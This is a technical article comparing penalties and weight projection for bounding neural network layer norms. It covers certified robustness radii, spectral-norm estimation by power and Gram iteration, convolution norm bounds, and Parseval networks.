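# Penalties versus projection for bounding the norms of neural network layers

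## What a bound on layer norms certifies

A neural network classifier passes an input, such as an image, through a chain of layers and outputs one score per class. It predicts the class with the highest score. Most layers multiply their input by a matrix of learned weights and then apply a simple fixed function, the activation, to each entry of the result.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that imperceptible changes to an image could make a trained network misclassify it. To look for an explanation, they bounded the factor by which each layer could magnify a disturbance. They suggested penalizing those factors during training in the hope of reducing errors on new data.

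Later work also bounded layer norms to certify predictions, that is, to prove for a particular input that no perturbation below a stated size changes the prediction. It also added a second method, projection, which corrects the weights after each training step so that they obey a fixed limit, whereas a penalty only discourages them from growing. Which method is better depends largely on what the limit is for, and a certificate needs a limit that the final weights satisfy.

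### Lipschitz bounds and operator norms

A number L is a Lipschitz bound for a function f if

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y. The output never moves more than L times as far as the input. The smallest L that works is the function's Lipschitz constant; any larger number is also a bound, only a weaker one.

The double bars stand for the size of a vector, which can be measured in several ways. The l1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries, the l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the l∞ norm is the largest absolute entry. An l∞ limit on a perturbation to an image lets every pixel shift a little, while an l1 limit caps the total size of the shifts.

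A linear layer computes Wx + b from a weight matrix W and a constant vector b. Its outputs for two inputs x and y differ by W(x − y), because b cancels. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore the most that W can stretch a vector, which is the largest value of ‖Wa‖/‖a‖ over all nonzero vectors a. This value is called the operator norm of W. The same definition covers convolutions, which are linear maps with a constant added, and batch normalization, which rescales a layer's signals and has the same form once training is over and its statistics stay fixed.

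*Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk, Frank and colleagues, 2018) gives the operator norm of a layer's weight matrix W for each of the three vector norms. For l1, it is the largest sum of absolute values in any column, because an input of norm 1 produces a weighted sum of the columns in which the weights' absolute values total 1, and the norm of that sum can't exceed the norm of the largest column. For l∞, it is the largest sum of absolute values in any row, because each output entry is one row's weighted sum of inputs between −1 and 1, which is largest when every input is 1 or −1 with the same sign as its weight. For l2, it is the largest singular value of W, or spectral norm, which in general has no comparably short formula in terms of W's entries.

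Take the matrix with rows (3, 4) and (0, 0):

| Norm | Rule | Value | An input that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | largest absolute column sum | max(3, 4) = 4 | (0, 1), which maps to (4, 0) |
| l2 | largest singular value | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | (0.6, 0.8), which maps to (5, 0) |
| l∞ | largest absolute row sum | 3 + 4 = 7 | (1, 1), which maps to (7, 0) |

The singular value is easy to compute here only because the matrix has a single nonzero row, whose length is the singular value. A layer can meet a limit in one norm and break the same limit in another. For example, dividing this matrix by 5 gives it an l2 norm of 1, which meets a limit of 1, but an l∞ norm of 1.4, which exceeds it.

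### From single layers to a network

Suppose a first function has Lipschitz bound L₁ and a second, which acts on the first one's output, has bound L₂. A change of size d at the input is at most L₁d after the first function and at most L₂L₁d after the second. Repeating the step through a chain of n linear layers, with activations whose own constant is at most 1, gives the product bound:

L = ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₙ‖

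The same vector norm has to be used at every layer. Because the layer norms are multiplied together, small excesses over 1 also compound. Twenty layers of norm 1.05 give a product of about 2.65 instead of 1.

The condition on activations holds for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and for the S-shaped functions tanh and sigmoid. It fails for some newer activations. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives a constant of about 1.13 for the smooth activation GELU and about 1.1 for a similar one, Swish. The product has to include these constants too, and ten GELU activations alone multiply it by more than three.

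Gouk and colleagues assign a Lipschitz constant of 1 to max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window of an image. This is correct in l2 when the windows do not overlap. If one entry can fall in k windows, changing it can alter k outputs, and the l2 constant can be as high as √k, the factor in a general theorem in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018). The scheme does not cover the standard attention layers of transformers, which multiply input-dependent quantities by one another. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that these layers have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

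Many image networks consist of residual blocks, which add their input x to the output g(x) of an inner chain of layers. If the input moves by d, the direct path moves by d and the inner chain's output moves by at most its product bound times d. By the triangle inequality, the block's bound is 1 plus the bound of the inner chain. Holding every weight matrix at norm 1 therefore does not give a residual network a bound of 1. If the inner chains of ten blocks each have bound 1, each block has bound 2, and the ten blocks together have bound 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

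The exact Lipschitz constant would be more useful than the product bound, but Virmaux and Scaman (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing it is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for networks in general. The product bound is usually loose. For one network trained without norm control, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated it at about 40 times the true constant.

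### From the bound to a certified radius

The margin M of a prediction is the score of the predicted class minus the highest other score. A perturbation can change the prediction only if it reduces the predicted class's lead over some other class by at least M.

Write u for the change in the predicted class's score, v for the change in the rival's score, and r for the size of the perturbation. The rival catches up only if v − u reaches M, and v − u is never more than |u| + |v|. The Lipschitz bound limits the whole vector of score changes to size Lr. What remains is to ask how large |u| + |v| can be within that limit, and the answer depends on the norm:

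- In l1, |u| + |v| is part of a sum that totals at most Lr. The prediction is safe whenever r < M/L.
- In l2, |u| + |v| is at most √2 times √(u² + v²), and so at most √2 Lr. The prediction is safe whenever r < M/(√2 L).
- In l∞, each of the two scores can move by the full Lr, one down and the other up, for a total of 2Lr. The prediction is safe whenever r < M/(2L).

These limits are the certified radii. The formula M/(2^(1−1/p) L) gives all of them, with 1/p taken as zero for l∞. Luo and colleagues prove it for general p using Hölder's inequality, and Brau and colleagues state an equivalent form.

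In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) state that a prediction withstands all l∞ perturbations smaller than ε if, in the notation used here, M > Lε/2. Working through the l∞ case by hand gives M > 2Lε instead, so the printed condition allows a radius four times too large.

The matrix from the table provides a counterexample to the printed condition. As a complete two-class classifier, it has scores 3x₁ + 4x₂ and 0. At the input (1, 1) the scores are 7 and 0, so M is 7, and the l∞ bound L is also 7. The printed condition would certify every perturbation smaller than 2, but subtracting 1.1 from both entries of the input gives scores of −0.7 and 0, which flips the prediction. The derived radius of 0.5 is safe. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2021) and *Rethinking Lipschitz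 Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) both give the l∞ radius with the factor of one half.

A certified radius can be correct and still be smaller than the true distance to a tie. In this example the nearest tie between the two scores is at an l∞ distance of 1, twice the certified radius. The gap arises because the general argument has to allow for the rival score to rise, while here it stays at zero. In l2 the certified radius is about 0.99 and the true distance is 1.4. In l1 both are 1.75.

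Tsuzuku and colleagues also offer a sharper l2 test that treats the last layer separately for each pair of classes. It multiplies the bound for the earlier layers by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight rows, which removes the factor √2. The example has no earlier layers and its rows differ by (3, 4), which has length 5, so the radius becomes 7/5, equal to the true distance.

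The certified radius depends only on the ratio of the margin M to the bound L, so halving the last layer's weights and biases, which halves both, leaves the radius unchanged. A large margin alone proves very little. Brau and colleagues perturbed an image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and tracked the margins of two classifiers. An ordinary ResNet-56, a residual network, started with a margin of 10.2 and lost all of it within an l2 distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz bound of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image. The certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable, so a confidently wrong prediction also has a certified radius and stays wrong throughout it.

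### Keeping the norms small, and measuring them

A penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows with the layers' norms, such as a coefficient λ times the sum of their squares. The optimizer then balances performance on the training data against smaller norms. Raising λ puts more weight on small norms, but the final norms also depend on the data and the rest of the loss, so the penalty does not guarantee that they reach a chosen target.

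Projection and rescaling change the weights directly. If a layer's norm exceeds a target c after an ordinary optimizer step, projection replaces the weight matrix with the nearest matrix, in some stated distance, that meets the target, while rescaling divides the matrix by ‖W‖/c. With c = 1 in l2, rescaling turns the example's first row into (0.6, 0.8). Gouk and colleagues rescale in all three norms, and *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) applies the same rule in l2.

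Reparameterization lets the optimizer change a set of free parameters without restriction, and computes the network's weights from them with a formula whose output always meets the limit. The simplest such formula divides a matrix by its own norm. Anil and colleagues use a more elaborate one that brings every singular value close to 1. Related methods build the limit into the optimizer's update rule, so the weights themselves never leave the allowed set.

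Measuring the finished weights is a separate step from training, whether the training used a penalty or projection. The L in a certificate must be at least the true Lipschitz constant of the deployed network. The sums for l1 and l∞ can be computed directly, but the spectral norm needs an iterative estimate. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) distinguishes estimates that approach the norm from below, such as power iteration, from those that approach it from above, such as Gram iteration. An estimate from below can make L too small and the claimed radius too large. A true upper bound gives a valid certificate even for a network whose penalty missed its target, though the radius may be too small to be useful.

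## Computing a layer's norm so that the result is a true upper bound

The l1 and l∞ sums extend easily to convolutions. The spectral norm is harder to bound because power iteration approaches it from below, and convolutions add two more ways to underestimate it. An underestimate can't be used for a certificate.

### Exact sums for l1 and l∞

For a fully connected layer, the column and row sums use each weight once, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of weights. The sums are exact apart from rounding error.

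A convolutional layer slides small filters, often 3×3 grids of weights, across an image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products. Its input and output usually have several channels (a color photograph has three), and a separate filter F_ij connects each input channel j to each output channel i. The operation is linear, so a matrix W describes it, but W is impractical to build because it is so large. *Fantastic Four* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) gives its size as 802,816 rows by 150,528 columns for a typical first layer with 7×7 filters and 224×224 images.

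Gouk and colleagues avoid the matrix by working out its sums from the filters. Write |F_ij| for the sum of the absolute values of one filter's weights. Then

‖W‖₁ = the largest value over input channels j of Σᵢ |F_ij|

‖W‖∞ = the largest value over output channels i of Σⱼ |F_ij|

Each column of W lists the weights that connect one input pixel to the output. As the filters slide across the image, each of their weights multiplies that pixel once. Each row lists the weights that contribute to one output pixel. If a layer has two input channels and one output channel, and its filters have absolute sums 2 and 5, its l1 norm (the largest absolute column sum) is 5 and its l∞ norm (the largest absolute row sum) is 7.

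A filter near the border extends past the edge of the image. Zero padding fills the missing pixels with zeros, while circular padding takes them from the opposite edge. Gouk and colleagues derive their formulas for circular padding. The formulas stay exact under zero padding if the image is at least as wide as the filter, because a pixel in the middle is still multiplied by every weight. If the stride, the number of pixels the filter moves at each step, is greater than one, a pixel may be multiplied by only some of the weights. The l1 formula can then overstate the norm, but the result is still an upper bound.

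### Power iteration and Gram iteration

Power iteration searches for the direction that W stretches most. It starts from a random vector x and repeats two steps:

1. Multiply x by W, and multiply the result by the transpose Wᵀ.
2. Divide the new vector by its length, which keeps the numbers in a manageable range.

The estimate at any stage is ‖Wx‖/‖x‖. Any x is a sum of components along W's right singular vectors, and each round multiplies the component for singular value σᵢ by σᵢ². The component with the largest singular value therefore grows relative to the others, and x turns toward its direction.

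Power iteration never overestimates a layer's spectral norm, however many rounds it runs. The spectral norm of a weight matrix W is the largest value of ‖Wv‖/‖v‖ over all nonzero vectors v, and power iteration evaluates this ratio at only one vector.

The diagonal matrix diag(1, 0.9) has spectral norm 1. It maps the starting vector (1, 1) to (1, 0.9), a stretch of 0.951, which is the first estimate of the norm. One round of power iteration changes the vector's direction to (1, 0.81), where the stretch is 0.962. Each further round shrinks the second component by another factor of 0.81 relative to the first, and the estimate passes 0.999 only after eleven rounds. Progress is slow because the two singular values are close. Luo and colleagues state the method for matrices with a single dominant singular value. If the starting vector were (0, 1), the estimate would stay at 0.9, but a random start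 makes this very unlikely.

*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the product of spectral norms arguably the most popular Lipschitz bound for large networks in practice, and recommends power iteration for computing it efficiently. But power iteration can underestimate each norm, and a product of underestimates need not be an upper bound. If each of twenty layers comes out 3.3% too low, the product is about half of what it should be, which nearly doubles the certified radius.

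Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, approach the norm from the other side. Their method repeatedly multiplies a matrix by its own transpose:

G₁ = W, and Gₜ₊₁ = GₜᵀGₜ

The estimate at stage t is ‖Gₜ‖_F raised to the power 2^(1−t), where ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

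The proof that this is an upper bound is short. Let W have singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₘ. Multiplying a matrix by its transpose squares its singular values, so those of Gₜ are the σᵢ raised to the power 2^(t−1). The squared Frobenius norm of any matrix equals the sum of its squared singular values. With q = 2^t, this makes the estimate

(σ₁^q + σ₂^q + … + σₘ^q)^(1/q)

which is known as the Schatten q-norm of W. The sum contains σ₁^q, and no other term is negative, so the estimate is at least σ₁. No term exceeds σ₁^q either, so the estimate is at most m^(1/q) σ₁, and m^(1/q) falls rapidly to 1 as q doubles. With 1,000 singular values, the estimate at stage 11 is at most 0.34% too high, whatever the matrix.

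For diag(1, 0.9) the two methods give:

| Estimate | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.951 | 1.345 |
| 2nd | 0.962 | 1.134 |
| 3rd | 0.971 | 1.046 |
| 4th | 0.979 | 1.011 |
| 5th | 0.985 | 1.001 |

The first Gram estimate is simply the Frobenius norm of W, a crude but valid bound that needs no iteration at all.

Delattre and colleagues compared Gram iteration with power iteration on 100 random matrices of 2,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Gram iteration converged to within numerical precision in fewer than 15 iterations every time. Power iteration took at least 90 iterations, often more than 2,000, and sometimes up to 5,000. Its estimate was on average 3.3% too low after 10 iterations and still 0.14% too low after 100. Gram iteration's estimate was about 0.0007% too high after 10 iterations.

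A Gram step takes more computation than a round of power iteration because it multiplies two matrices rather than a matrix and a vector. Graphics processors multiply matrices quickly, however, and in the same experiment ten Gram steps took under 2 milliseconds, while 1,000 rounds of power iteration took about 100 milliseconds. Repeated squaring makes the entries overflow quickly, so the published algorithm divides by the Frobenius norm at each step and keeps a running total of the logarithms of these divisors. It then puts the factors back at the end, because without them the result is no longer an upper bound.

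Power iteration is still useful as a check. Up to rounding error, the true norm lies between the power iteration estimate and the Gram estimate, so the upper bound is tight if the two estimates are close.

### Why the reshaped kernel is too small

Power iteration needs only products with W and Wᵀ. For a convolution, Gouk and colleagues compute these by running the layer forward and then applying the matching transposed convolution. This automatically accounts for the layer's padding and stride, but the estimate still approaches the true norm from below, so it is not a guaranteed upper bound.

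Many implementations take a shortcut instead. They arrange the filter weights (the kernel) into a small matrix R, with one row per output channel and one column for each weight that feeds it, and use R's spectral norm as the layer's norm. Gouk and colleagues criticized this practice because the norm of R can be far from that of W.

The norm of the reshaped kernel matrix R can be well below the layer's true norm. For example, a single 3×3 averaging filter has nine weights of 1/9, so R is one row of nine entries, with norm √(9/81) = 1/3. With circular padding, the layer returns a uniform gray image unchanged, so its true norm is at least 1. It is also at most 1, because the output is the average of nine shifted copies of the input, each with the same norm as the input. The reshaped norm is therefore a third of the true norm. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) gives simple bounds for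 circular layers with one input or output channel, and these bounds are exact when all weights are positive.

The shortcut fails because R describes what the layer does to one patch of the image, while the layer processes many overlapping patches. With a k×k filter, a pixel can appear in k² of them. This observation also leads to a repair. The squared length of the output is the sum of the squared lengths of R times each patch, which is at most ‖R‖² times the sum of the patches' squared lengths. That sum counts each pixel at most k² times, so

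‖W‖₂ ≤ k ‖R‖₂

The argument works for both kinds of padding and for any stride. For the averaging filter, the bound is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is the exact norm, so no smaller factor would be safe in general. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba, 2024) also proves that ‖R‖₂ never exceeds the true norm, because R is part of the full matrix W. Any error in the uncorrected shortcut is therefore an underestimate, which is unsafe when an upper bound is needed.

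Singla and Feizi prove the corrected bound for circular layers with stride 1, along with three others that arrange the kernel differently, and take the smallest of the four. Their measurements on ResNet18, a residual network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, show how much the shortcut misses in practice:

| Layer (outputs × inputs, filter) | Reshaped norm | Times filter width | True norm |
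|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 3, 7×7 | 4.13 | 28.89 | 15.92 |
| 64 × 64, 3×3 (first of its kind) | 3.11 | 9.33 | 6.01 |
| 512 × 512, 3×3 (last layer) | 2.75 | 8.26 | 7.48 |

Using k‖R‖₂ in a certificate requires an upper bound on ‖R‖₂. Gram iteration on R computes one, and the amount of computation does not depend on the image size.

### Frequencies and padding

For circular layers the exact norm is within reach. A circular convolution maps a wave pattern to a wave of the same frequency, changing only its strength and phase in each channel. On an n×n image there are n² such frequencies, and at each one the layer acts as a small matrix with a row per output channel and a column per input channel. Write K(a, b) for the matrix of all weights at position (a, b) in the filters. The small matrix at frequency (u, v) is

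D(u, v) = Σ K(a, b) e^(−2πi(au + bv)/n)

where the sum runs over all filter positions. Waves of different frequencies are orthogonal, so they can't reinforce one another, and the layer's spectral norm is the largest spectral norm among the n² matrices D(u, v). For the averaging filter each of these matrices is a single number, and the largest is the sum of the weights, 1, at frequency zero.

*The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2018) introduced this method, using the fast Fourier transform to produce the small matrices and a full singular value decomposition for each. *LFA applied to CNNs* (Van Betteray, Rottmann and Kahl, 2025) evaluates the sum for D(u, v) directly, which saves a factor of log n in the transform. At ordinary sizes the gain is modest, with 16 channels on a 256×256 image taking 2.30 seconds instead of 2.51. Delattre and colleagues save more time by replacing the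 decompositions with Gram iteration, run on all n² matrices in parallel. The largest of these estimates is an upper bound on the circular layer's norm.

Most image networks use zero padding, which gives a different norm from circular padding. With zero padding, the averaging filter has norm 0.76 on a 4×4 image, 0.92 on 8×8 and 0.99 on 32×32, while with circular padding its norm is 1 at every size. In layers with 16 channels, Van Betteray and colleagues found that the singular values under the two kinds of padding differed visibly on small images but were nearly the same on larger ones.

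Here the circular value is an upper bound, but it isn't always. For the one-dimensional filter (−1, 2, −1)/4 on a row of three pixels, the circular norm is 0.75 and the zero-padded norm is about 0.854. The filter responds most strongly to values that alternate in sign from one pixel to the next, and signs can't alternate all the way around a ring of three pixels.

A circular bound covers the zero-padded layer if it is computed for a slightly larger image. Suppose we add zeros to an image of width n until its width is n + k − 1, apply the circular layer, and keep only the outputs at the zero-padded layer's positions. These outputs match the zero-padded layer's because the filter wraps around only onto zeros. Adding zeros doesn't change the input's norm, and discarding outputs can't increase the output's norm. The zero-padded norm at width n is therefore at most the circular norm at width n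 + k − 1. In the three-pixel example, the bound is 0.905, the circular norm on a ring of five pixels. The bound also holds for larger strides, which only discard more outputs.

*Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, by Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), gives a correction factor for this purpose. The stage-t Gram bound for a circular layer on an n×n grid is multiplied by (1 − α)^(−1/2^t). Here α = 2^t⌊k/2⌋/n, and ⌊k/2⌋ is 1 for a 3×3 filter. A companion theorem uses the same factor to extend a bound computed on a small grid to circular layers on larger images.

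The printed α is too small by a factor of two. The proof uses a result about trigonometric polynomials in which α is twice the degree divided by n, and the polynomial here has degree 2^t⌊k/2⌋. The companion theorem fails for the 3×3 filter with rows (4, −2, 4), (−2, 1, −2) and (4, −2, 4), all divided by 9. This filter's circular norm on a 3×3 image is 1. The printed factor at t = 1 is √3, so the theorem bounds the norm on a 6×6 image by about 1.73. But the filter multiplies a 6×6 checkerboard of 1s and −1s by 25/9, or about 2.78.

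If α is doubled and stays below 1, both theorems follow from the result that the proof cites. The correction is then small on a fine grid, which can be larger than the image. For a 3×3 filter at stage 5 on a 256×256 grid, it adds about 0.9%. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) also adjusts circular singular values to describe zero-padded layers, but its algorithm is designed to give a good approximation, which is not enough for a certificate.

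The 2024 paper also applies Gram iteration directly to zero-padded layers, rather than starting from the circular case. It convolves the filters with one another instead of multiplying enormous matrices, then applies a row-sum formula like the one for l∞. The filters nearly double in width at each step, from 3 to 5, 9 and 17, so memory limits the number of steps. In tests on 32×32 images with up to 32 channels, small enough to compute the true norm for comparison, six steps gave the most accurate of the bounds tested. The estimate from power iteration was still below the true norm after 100 rounds.

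### How the errors add up in a network

Delattre and colleagues (2023) compared several methods on the layers of ResNet18, using 100 rounds of power iteration with zero padding as the reference. For one layer, the method of Singla and Feizi returned 2.03, below the reference value of 2.05. The layer has 1×1 filters, so k is 1 and the reshaped matrix R describes the layer exactly. The bound therefore had no slack to offset the error from the 50 rounds of power iteration used to evaluate it. The inequality is correct, but it guarantees an upper bound only if the value used for the norm of R is also an upper bound.

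Padding caused a similar error elsewhere in the same comparison. The paper describes its own estimates as always above the reference, but for one 3×3 layer its table lists a circular value of 4.39 and a zero-padded reference of 4.41. The circular value is only half a percent lower, but this means it is not an upper bound. Computing the circular norm at the enlarged width would fix this.

Errors in the safe direction have a cost too, because they multiply. Delattre and colleagues combined the layer estimates into a bound for the whole network and divided it by the bound from the reference values:

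| Network | Gram iteration | Singla and Feizi |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 1.14 | 23.90 |
| ResNet18 | 1.47 | 87.93 |
| ResNet152 | 1.92 | about 84,000 |

For ResNet18, the looser estimates give a network bound about 60 times larger than Gram iteration's, and a certified radius 60 times smaller. The remaining factor of 1.47 between Gram iteration's bound and the reference comes from the difference in padding and from the reference itself, which is an underestimate. Exact singular values for circular padding also give 1.47, so the gap is not due to slack in Gram iteration. The exact calculation took 185 seconds, and Gram iteration took 0.039 seconds.

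### Cheaper estimates from 2024 and 2025

Grishina and colleagues looked for a bound that is tighter than the one from the reshaped kernel but takes as little compute. They keep the kernel as an array with four indices (output channel, input channel, height and width) and find the largest value it can give when multiplied by four unit vectors, one for each index. Multiplying this value by k gives an upper bound on the layer's norm for either type of padding, and a modified version covers larger strides. The bound is never looser than Singla and Feizi's. On random filters, it exceeded the true norm by 1% to 13%, while Singla and Feizi's exceeded it by 65% to 165%. On the 3×3 layers of a trained ResNet18, the new bound was 1% to 43% too high.

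The four-index norm is difficult to compute. The algorithm improves one unit vector at a time, as power iteration does, so it approaches the norm from below and can stop at a local maximum. Grishina and colleagues suggest restarting it several times, which makes a bad result less likely but does not rule it out. The vectors also have to be complex, because for one kernel in the paper the best real vectors lead to a value below the layer's norm. These problems matter little for a training penalty, but a certificate needs a value guaranteed to be at least as large as the layer's norm.

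Naumov, Rakhuba and colleagues (2025), in *On Upper Bounds for the Matrix Spectral Norm*, accept a small chance of failure in exchange for speed. Their estimator, Counterbalance, needs only three products of the matrix or its transpose with a vector. It draws two random vectors x and y with independent, normally distributed entries and computes

θ √( (‖WᵀWx‖/‖Wx‖)² + ‖Wy‖² )

The first term is a power-iteration estimate, which works well when one singular value dominates. The second tends to be large when many singular values are similar in size. The multiplier θ sets the risk that the result falls below the true norm. For any matrix, θ = 1.76 keeps this risk under 5%, and θ = 6.45 keeps it under 0.1%. The stricter setting is more relevant for a network, because a 5% risk in each of twenty layers could add up to a 64% chance that at least one estimate is too low.

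The estimates can also be very loose. On a convolutional layer's matrix, scaled to have spectral norm 1, Counterbalance at the 5% setting overestimated the norm by 25.8 on average. The Frobenius norm, which is always an upper bound on the spectral norm, is only about 15 for the same matrix. It also takes less computation for a circular convolution with stride 1 on an n × n input, where it equals n times the square root of the sum of the squared filter weights.

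## Training with a penalty, and why the target is missed

Training with a penalty settles where the gradients of the penalty and the rest of the loss cancel. With the most common penalties, the layer's norm at that point is rarely the target.

### The main penalties and their gradients

The most direct penalty adds (λ/2)σ₁² to the loss for each layer, where σ₁ is the largest singular value of the layer's weight matrix W. Luo and colleagues credit this form to Yoshida and Miyato, who proposed it in 2017 to improve accuracy on new data.

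Let u and v be the unit vectors for which Wv = σ₁u, so that v is the direction W stretches most. If σ₁ is larger than every other singular value, its gradient with respect to W is the matrix uvᵀ, and the gradient of the penalty is λσ₁uvᵀ. A gradient step on the penalty with learning rate η therefore multiplies σ₁ by 1 − ηλ and leaves the other singular values unchanged. Weight decay, which subtracts a small multiple of W at each step, shrinks all the singular values in the same proportion. Power iteration produces u and v along with its estimate of σ₁, so computing the gradient takes almost no extra work.

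Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, used a penalty with a target built in. It pulls W toward a matrix with orthonormal rows or columns, whose singular values all equal 1:

(β/4) ‖WᵀW − I‖_F²

Here I is the identity matrix. The gradient of the penalty is β(WWᵀ − I)W. Cisse and colleagues print the penalty with a factor of β/2, which would double this gradient. A factor of β/4 matches the gradient and the update they use. If W has more columns than rows, WᵀW can't equal I. Replacing WᵀW with WWᵀ changes the penalty only by a constant, so the gradient stays the same.

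A hinge penalty acts only on layers that exceed the target c. The three compare as follows:

| Penalty | Term for one layer | Gradient | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared spectral norm | (λ/2)σ₁² | λσ₁uvᵀ | pulls σ₁ toward 0, whatever its size |
| Orthogonality | (β/4)‖WᵀW − I‖_F² | β(WWᵀ − I)W | pulls every nonzero singular value toward 1, from above or below |
| Hinge | λ max(0, σ₁ − c) | λuvᵀ if σ₁ > c, otherwise 0 | pulls σ₁ down to c and then stops |

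### Where the weights settle

A layer with a single positive weight w shows how the balance works. Its norm is w. Suppose the target is 1 and the rest of the loss is (w − 3)²/2, which is smallest at w = 3. With the orthogonality penalty (β/4)(w² − 1)² added, the minimum lies where the pull of the loss equals the pull of the penalty:

3 − w = βw(w² − 1)

At w = 1 the left side is 2 and the right side is zero. Increasing w from there still reduces the loss, and the penalty's gradient is zero, so the minimum lies above 1 however large β is.

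| β | Minimum | Product over 50 such layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.442 | about 90 million |
| 10 | 1.085 | about 58 |
| 100 | 1.010 | about 1.6 |

For large β, the excess over 1 is roughly 1/β, so halving the excess requires doubling β. A larger β also makes the loss more sharply curved, which limits the learning rate. In this example, plain gradient descent is stable near the minimum only for learning rates below about 0.32 when β = 1, and below about 0.0097 when β = 100.

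The squared spectral norm penalty behaves differently because its formula doesn't include the target. In the same example, the minimum is at w = 3/(1 + λ), which is 1.5 for λ = 1, exactly 1 for λ = 2 and 0.27 for λ = 10. The coefficient that hits the target depends on how strongly the loss pulls w away from zero. If the loss were lowest at w = 5 instead of w = 3, λ would have to be 4. In a network, the loss pulls on each layer with a different strength, so a single λ shared by all of them will leave some norms above the target and others needlessly far below it.

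### Parseval networks

Minimizing the orthogonality penalty fully after every optimizer step would keep each W orthogonal. Cisse and colleagues considered this too expensive, and noted that it could also move the weights far from where the optimizer had just put them. They take one gradient step on the penalty instead:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

This line is labeled a projection in the published algorithm, but it isn't one in the usual sense, because the result is not the nearest orthogonal matrix and is generally not orthogonal at all.

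The effect on the singular values is easy to work out. If W = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition, then WWᵀW = UΣ³Vᵀ, so the update keeps the singular vectors and maps each singular value σ to

(1 + β)σ − βσ³

On the CIFAR image sets, Cisse and colleagues used β = 0.0003. One step then lowers a singular value of 1.1 by 0.0003 × 1.1 × 0.21, or about 0.00007. Even if the loss had no effect on the singular value, lowering it to 1.01 would take about 3,600 steps, or about nine passes through the 50,000 training images at the paper's batch size of 128.

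It would also never reach 1. Each step multiplies the distance to 1 by 1 − βσ(σ + 1), which at this β is positive for every σ below about 57. So a singular value that starts slightly above 1 gets closer to 1 with each update but stays above it.

During training, the loss moves the weights by the learning rate η times its gradient, but the Parseval update uses β without multiplying it by η. The effective penalty coefficient is therefore β/η, which corresponds to β in the one-weight example. On CIFAR, the learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of five three times, to 0.0008. Ignoring momentum, this raised the effective coefficient from 0.003 to 0.375, so most of the tightening can only happen late in training. Both values are below the smallest coefficient in the table above, but the loss of a trained network may pull on a layer far less strongly than the loss in the one-weight example.

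For large fully connected layers, Cisse and colleagues applied the update to only a random subset of the rows at each step, and found that sampling 30% of them worked well. A given pair of rows then falls into the same subset in about 9% of steps, and the update pushes the two toward orthogonality only in those steps.

A Parseval network also takes a weighted average of the two branches in each residual block instead of adding them, using learned weights that are nonnegative and sum to 1. After each training step, the algorithm replaces these weights with the nearest ones that satisfy both conditions, which is a true projection. If each branch has a bound of at most 1, so does the average. The final classification layer gets only ordinary weight decay, so the network as a whole would not have a bound of 1 even if every hidden layer met its target exactly.

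Cisse and colleagues checked the Parseval update by plotting singular values for two layers of a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10. The values were tightly clustered around 1. Without the update they were widely spread, and with weight decay many were close to zero. The plots show that the update works well as a regularizer, but some values in the cluster are above 1, so the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value, is also above 1.

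The robustness tests used the fast gradient sign method, an attack that changes every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the loss. The table gives accuracy in percent for wide residual networks trained without adversarial examples. Perturbation sizes are fractions of the image's l2 norm, converted from the paper's signal-to-noise ratios.

| Test images | Ordinary network | Orthogonality only | With weighted averages too |
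|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unperturbed | 95.63 | 95.82 | 96.28 |
| CIFAR-10, about 1% | 76.62 | 78.79 | 81.76 |
| CIFAR-10, about 2.2% | 67.21 | 61.38 | 69.10 |
| CIFAR-100, unperturbed | 79.70 | 81.07 | 80.72 |
| CIFAR-100, about 1% | 44.62 | 49.97 | 55.41 |
| CIFAR-100, about 2.2% | 34.49 | 32.99 | 41.19 |

The full method improved accuracy in every row, by up to 11 percentage points. The orthogonality update alone made the networks less accurate than ordinary ones under the larger perturbation. Training on adversarial examples worked much better at that size. Otherwise ordinary networks trained this way reached 84.87% on CIFAR-10 and 51.78% on CIFAR-100, though the test used the same kind of attack as their training.

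The paper gives no certified radii, and its attack results can't replace them. The attack takes a single step, and a stronger one might succeed where it fails. The attack also limits the perturbation in the l∞ norm, while the orthogonality penalty controls the l2 norm.

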